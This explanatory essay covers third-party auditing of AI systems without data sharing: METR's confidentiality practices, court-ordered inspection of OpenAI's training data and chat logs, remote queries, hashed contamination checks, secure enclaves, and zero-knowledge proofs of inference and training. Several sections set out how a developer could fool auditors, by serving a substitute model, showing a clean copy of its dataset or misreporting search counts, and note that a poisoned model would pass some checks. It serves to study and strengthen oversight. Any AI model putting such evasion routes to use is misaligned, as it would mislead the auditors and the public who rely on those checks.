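An exclusive record also lets a firm publish only the good news. Suppose a chatbot company measures every three months how often its model gives dangerous advice, and the true rate never changes. The measurements vary by chance, and in four quarters out of eight the rate appears to fall by 10%. If the company announces only those four results, a reader who combines them will calculate that the rate has fallen to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of its original level. Every announcement is accurate, but the improvement of about a third isn't real. Outsiders could discover this only if they had the measurements from the other four quarters.

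A company can make selective reporting harder by committing in advance to what it will measure and when. Waymo updates its figures on the same schedule as the federal crash reports and publicly logs changes to its method. It has also published the human fatal-crash rate it intends to compare its cars against once they have driven far enough. If the cars do badly by that measure and Waymo leaves out the comparison, the omission will be hard to overlook.

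## Can outsiders check a system without being given its data?

Even when a company commits in advance to what it will publish, outsiders have to trust the records behind its figures unless they can check them. An auditor can do this without taking a copy, by reading the records in a locked room, sending a program to search them, or asking for a mathematical proof about them.

### People and rooms

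The oldest method is to show the secret to a few people who promise not to repeat it. A confidentiality agreement lets a company sue an evaluator who leaks information, but it can't prevent accidental leaks, so METR also has internal rules. As of February 2026, it sorts information into six levels, from public facts to material that only one project team may see. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can generate or read its answers. Staff practise handling awkward questions, because even confirming that METR has no access to one model would help someone work out which models it can access.

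The auditor learns whatever the company agrees to show. The company trusts the auditor to keep that information confidential, and the public has to rely on the auditor's conclusions, as with METR's redacted findings about Anthropic. METR also tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on AI developers. This protects the developers' secrets, but an evaluator who has seen something worrying in private can't hint at it in conversation.

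A company depends less on inspectors to keep its data secret if the data stays on its own computers. The most detailed examples come from copyright lawsuits, because judges can order a company to show its training data during discovery, when each side must share relevant evidence with the other. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers and experts for a group of authors inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. Visitors had to sign nondisclosure agreements and leave their phones and cameras outside.

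Outsiders who inspect data on a company's machines depend on the company to preserve their evidence. The *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, searched the training data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI provided. The *Times* and another newspaper publisher told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours looking for their articles when, on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the work but not the file names and folder structure, so the publishers couldn't use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested.

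### Twenty million conversations

The two sides also fought over who should search ChatGPT's conversations for copied articles. They had narrowed tens of billions of chat logs to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) objected to producing the rest, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did.

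Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal and ordered it to produce the entire sample. She reasoned that even conversations without the publishers' content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. According to the National Law Review, she thought three safeguards addressed the privacy concerns: the sample was a small share of the logs, identifying details would be removed, and a court order limited what the publishers could do with the data.

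District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders requiring OpenAI to give news outlets 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations on 5 January 2026 (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). He rejected OpenAI's argument that producing the logs would invade its users' privacy (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

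A safety auditor would want the whole sample for similar reasons. An auditor who receives only the conversations that a company's search selected can't tell what the search missed. A type of dangerous answer that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear about 200 times in a random sample of 20 million. But OpenAI's privacy objection is partly valid, since people type identifying details into their conversations and automatic removal can miss them. A safety auditor usually can't get a judge to overrule such an objection.

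### Sending the search to the data

In a remote query, the data stay on the company's computers and the auditor's program goes to them. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, tried it on a private training dataset that the research group EleutherAI hosted. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the steps:

1. The evaluator receives mock data, with the same layout as the real data but invented contents.
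2. The evaluator writes a search program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The owner of the data reads the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The program runs on the real data.
5. The owner inspects the results and decides what to release.

The evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents for three relatively benign biological agents, which stood in for more dangerous ones, and received only a summary of the results. The search found 79% of the relevant documents about a common soil bacterium but only 57% of those about influenza. Only 11% of the documents it flagged for RSV, a respiratory virus, were relevant. OpenMined was testing the procedure and deliberately used a simple keyword search, so these figures could improve. But an evaluator who can't read the documents will struggle to tell why a search went wrong, and OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a search's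 accuracy on other data first.

The evaluator also had to trust that EleutherAI ran the approved program on the promised data. OpenMined left proving this to future work.

### A contamination check, worked through

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of 1,000 secret test questions are in a developer's training data, because their presence would inflate the model's score. The auditor cuts each question into overlapping runs of eight words and puts each run through a hash function, which turns text into a short code, or fingerprint. The same words always produce the same fingerprint, and the only practical way to recover the words from a fingerprint is to guess them.

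The auditor sends the developer the fingerprints, grouped by question. The developer's system makes fingerprints of every run of eight words in the training data, looks for matches, and returns one number: 50 questions had at least one match. (Real checks also have to ignore stock phrases such as "which of the following is the best answer", which would match everywhere.)

The auditor learns that about 5% of the test is in the training data, but not which questions or where they came from. The developer can read only the questions that matched, and it already had their text. The developer would still need to limit the number of searches to stop the auditor from mapping the dataset.

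A search for matching eight-word runs can miss a test question that appears reworded in the training data. Suppose the test question is "A baker sells 48 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many loaves does she sell in total?" The training data might include this version: "On Tuesday a bakery sold 24 loaves, half of Monday's figure. What was the two-day total?" The answer to both is 72, but none of the 14 eight-word runs in the test question appears in the second version. The search would also miss a French translation.

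If another 150 questions are in the data only as paraphrases or translations, the model has seen 200 of the 1,000. Say it gets all of those right, along with 70% of the other 800. Its score is 76%. The auditor, who knows of only 50 familiar questions, removes 50 correct answers and calculates

(760 − 50) / (1,000 − 50) = 74.7%.

The corrected score is still almost five points too high. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on rephrased test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on the original tests. Searches for matching text did not detect the rephrased questions.

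Searching by meaning would catch more paraphrases. A program can turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Someone then has to decide how similar is too similar, since two independently written arithmetic problems can look alike. An embedding also reveals much more about a question than a hash does, so the auditor would be disclosing part of the secret test to the developer.

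The developer could also lie about the count. The auditor might test the search by including Wikipedia sentences that are almost certainly in the data. This would expose a broken search, but a dishonest developer could look up the matches, recognise the Wikipedia sentences and report only those.

### Hiding the questions from the developer

A secure enclave, which is a protected mode of a computer chip, deals with part of this problem. It encrypts everything in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, each party gets a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave and checks that it matches the software they agreed on. Both parties then upload their secrets, the program runs, and only the agreed results come out.

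In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, evaluated the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and the enclave hid the questions from Google. This kind of protection adds less than 5% computing overhead. An enclave could also hold a training dataset and a set of test questions, which would allow a search of the dataset for text similar in meaning to the questions without showing the questions to the developer.

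The encryption protects both parties as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together to break it. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the method requires trust in whoever designs and makes the hardware. In the Gemini test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and checked the report on the enclave's software. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all of Google's code for running the model because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI knowingly accepted this.

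Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work at Google, disclose these weaknesses and plan to address them. Their pilot shows that organisations will put real secrets into such a system, but it is weaker evidence that the system would withstand a dishonest host.

### Proofs about a model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. To use one, an AI company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The company can then attach proof to an answer that those weights produced it.

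In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets outsiders check a system without being given its data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't currently tell whether a reply came from the model a company named or from a cheaper substitute. An outside evaluator also can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. For example, a leaderboard ranked an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta never released. If Meta had published a fingerprint of each version, the fingerprints would have differed.

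Anthropic tested FlashProve on the public version of Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. Preparing the commitment, which is done once per model, took 39 minutes, and checking a proof took about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same number.

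Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it. An evaluator could reduce the burden by asking for proofs of only 1% of the answers, chosen at random afterwards, which would add 70% to 95% to the chip time of a test. If a company had used a different model for one answer in 20, it would have a 0.6% chance of going undetected in 100 such checks.

Anthropic calls the work intermediate progress. Its team used machine-checked proofs to establish the protocol's security, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the running code match. FlashProve also can't reveal anything about training, so a model trained on poisoned data would pass as long as the company served the model it had committed to.

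Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose a way to prove a model's test score. The company commits to a model, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the company proves how well the model did on them. Because the company commits first, it can't adapt the model to the questions. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, though Liang and colleagues timed these operations separately and did not time a complete audit.

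The company sees the questions in this scheme, so the auditor can't safely use them again. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, so a company with a design advantage would have to show the auditor its main secret. A company with a data advantage could take part without revealing its training data.

### Was that the dataset the company used?

A developer could defeat every search described so far by keeping two copies of its data. It could train on one, remove the test questions or pirated books from the other, and invite the auditor to inspect the clean copy. An enclave would not help, because the search would run correctly but on the wrong files.

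A developer could start by committing to the dataset before training, using a Merkle tree to combine the fingerprints of millions of documents into a single short code. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the dataset without showing the others. But the commitment only proves that the files haven't changed since the developer made it. Proving that the finished model was trained on those files requires separate evidence.

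*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that works in two stages. First, the developer commits to its data and model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can then ask questions about the data and receive answers with proofs. This is almost exactly what a contamination check needs, but the first stage takes a great deal of computation for a large model.

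Researchers have tried several ways of proving or recording how training happened. Kaizen proves each step of training, and VeriLoRA proves a step of fine-tuning. Instead of proving most steps, the system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records fingerprints of the data and the model at every step, links the records so that nobody can change one later without being detected, and reruns a few random steps to check that the results match. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a similar mix of cryptographic commitments and random checks, with devices that record the traffic between the developer's machines so that the developer can't invent a training run.

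| Method | Largest model tried | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A small image-recognition network | About 15 minutes per training step |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds per fine-tuning step |
| Liu and Sharma's records | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal | None yet | An estimated 2% to 10% of the training budget |

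At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days, even for a small network. The largest training runs involve far more steps on far bigger models. Random checks require much less computation, but they catch large deceptions more reliably than small ones. If the checker reruns 1% of the steps and the developer has falsified the data in 500 steps, the chance of missing every falsified step is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. With only ten falsified steps, the chance is about 90%. Even a few steps of a large training run can include thousands of documents, far more than the 250 or so used to plant a hidden trigger in earlier experiments.

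Liu and Sharma's system also needs more access than most leading companies give. It works fully when the checker has both the model and the training data, and partly when the checker has only the model's weights. It isn't designed for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers. Its practical form relies on the developer being unable to tamper with a scrambled program that runs alongside training.

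In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) link a model to an approved dataset, such as a hospital's records, without proving each training step, and they can generate a proof in under a second. They describe this as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the claimed data. That would reassure a hospital that the developer used its records, but it is less useful to someone looking for contamination or poisoning, who needs to know that the developer didn't add anything else.

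Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working prototype of their proposal would take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. Their design covers the first and largest stage of training for one type of model. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or the later reinforcement learning that shapes how a model behaves. A developer could prove that the first stage was clean and still add harmful examples afterwards. None of these methods works easily on models that companies have already trained without making commitments.

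Courts deal with the same problem by threatening penalties. A company that shows the other side a false dataset risks sanctions, and former employees may testify about what data it really used. A law that required developers to commit to their datasets before training, and punished false commitments, would deter deception in a similar way long before anyone could prove which data a full training run used.

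### Do companies refuse for technical or commercial reasons?

Several companies have agreed to pilots, mostly using material they could risk exposing. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes how Dailymotion and LinkedIn let outsiders send remote queries to their recommendation systems in 2023. Four outside researchers got access through the project. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an enclave, but OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open model OpenAI had published in 2019, as a stand-in for its own. The test data were five rows from a biology dataset. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google's test in 2026 was the first in which both sides protected real secrets.

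None of these pilots let an outsider search the full training data of a leading AI developer. No company seems to have publicly declined to allow such a search either, so companies' reasons for not allowing one can only be inferred.

Technical obstacles limit proofs of a whole training run, but they don't justify refusing a simple search of the training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported checking for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character pieces of each test question. An outside auditor could have supplied those pieces. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing cost as the main bottleneck in their enclave tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures as well as better technology. The legal and review costs should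 fall once companies have standard contracts and approved software, but someone has to be willing to pay for the first few audits.

Google had commercial reasons to take part in the double-blind test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that businesses and policymakers need to trust benchmark results, and a good score is more convincing if the developer couldn't have seen the questions. Google also sells the cloud service that hosted the test. It would have less to gain from a search of its training data. A clean result might earn it some credit, but a bad one could show that its scores were inflated or give copyright holders evidence.

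A count-only contamination check would help separate these motives. The auditor could limit the search to its own newly written test questions, which couldn't be used to look for copyrighted books or users' personal details, and the developer would report only how many of them appear in its training data. A company that refused even this could not plausibly cite privacy or computing costs, and it would have little reason to fear for its trade secrets. It might still worry that the number would cast doubt on its published scores.
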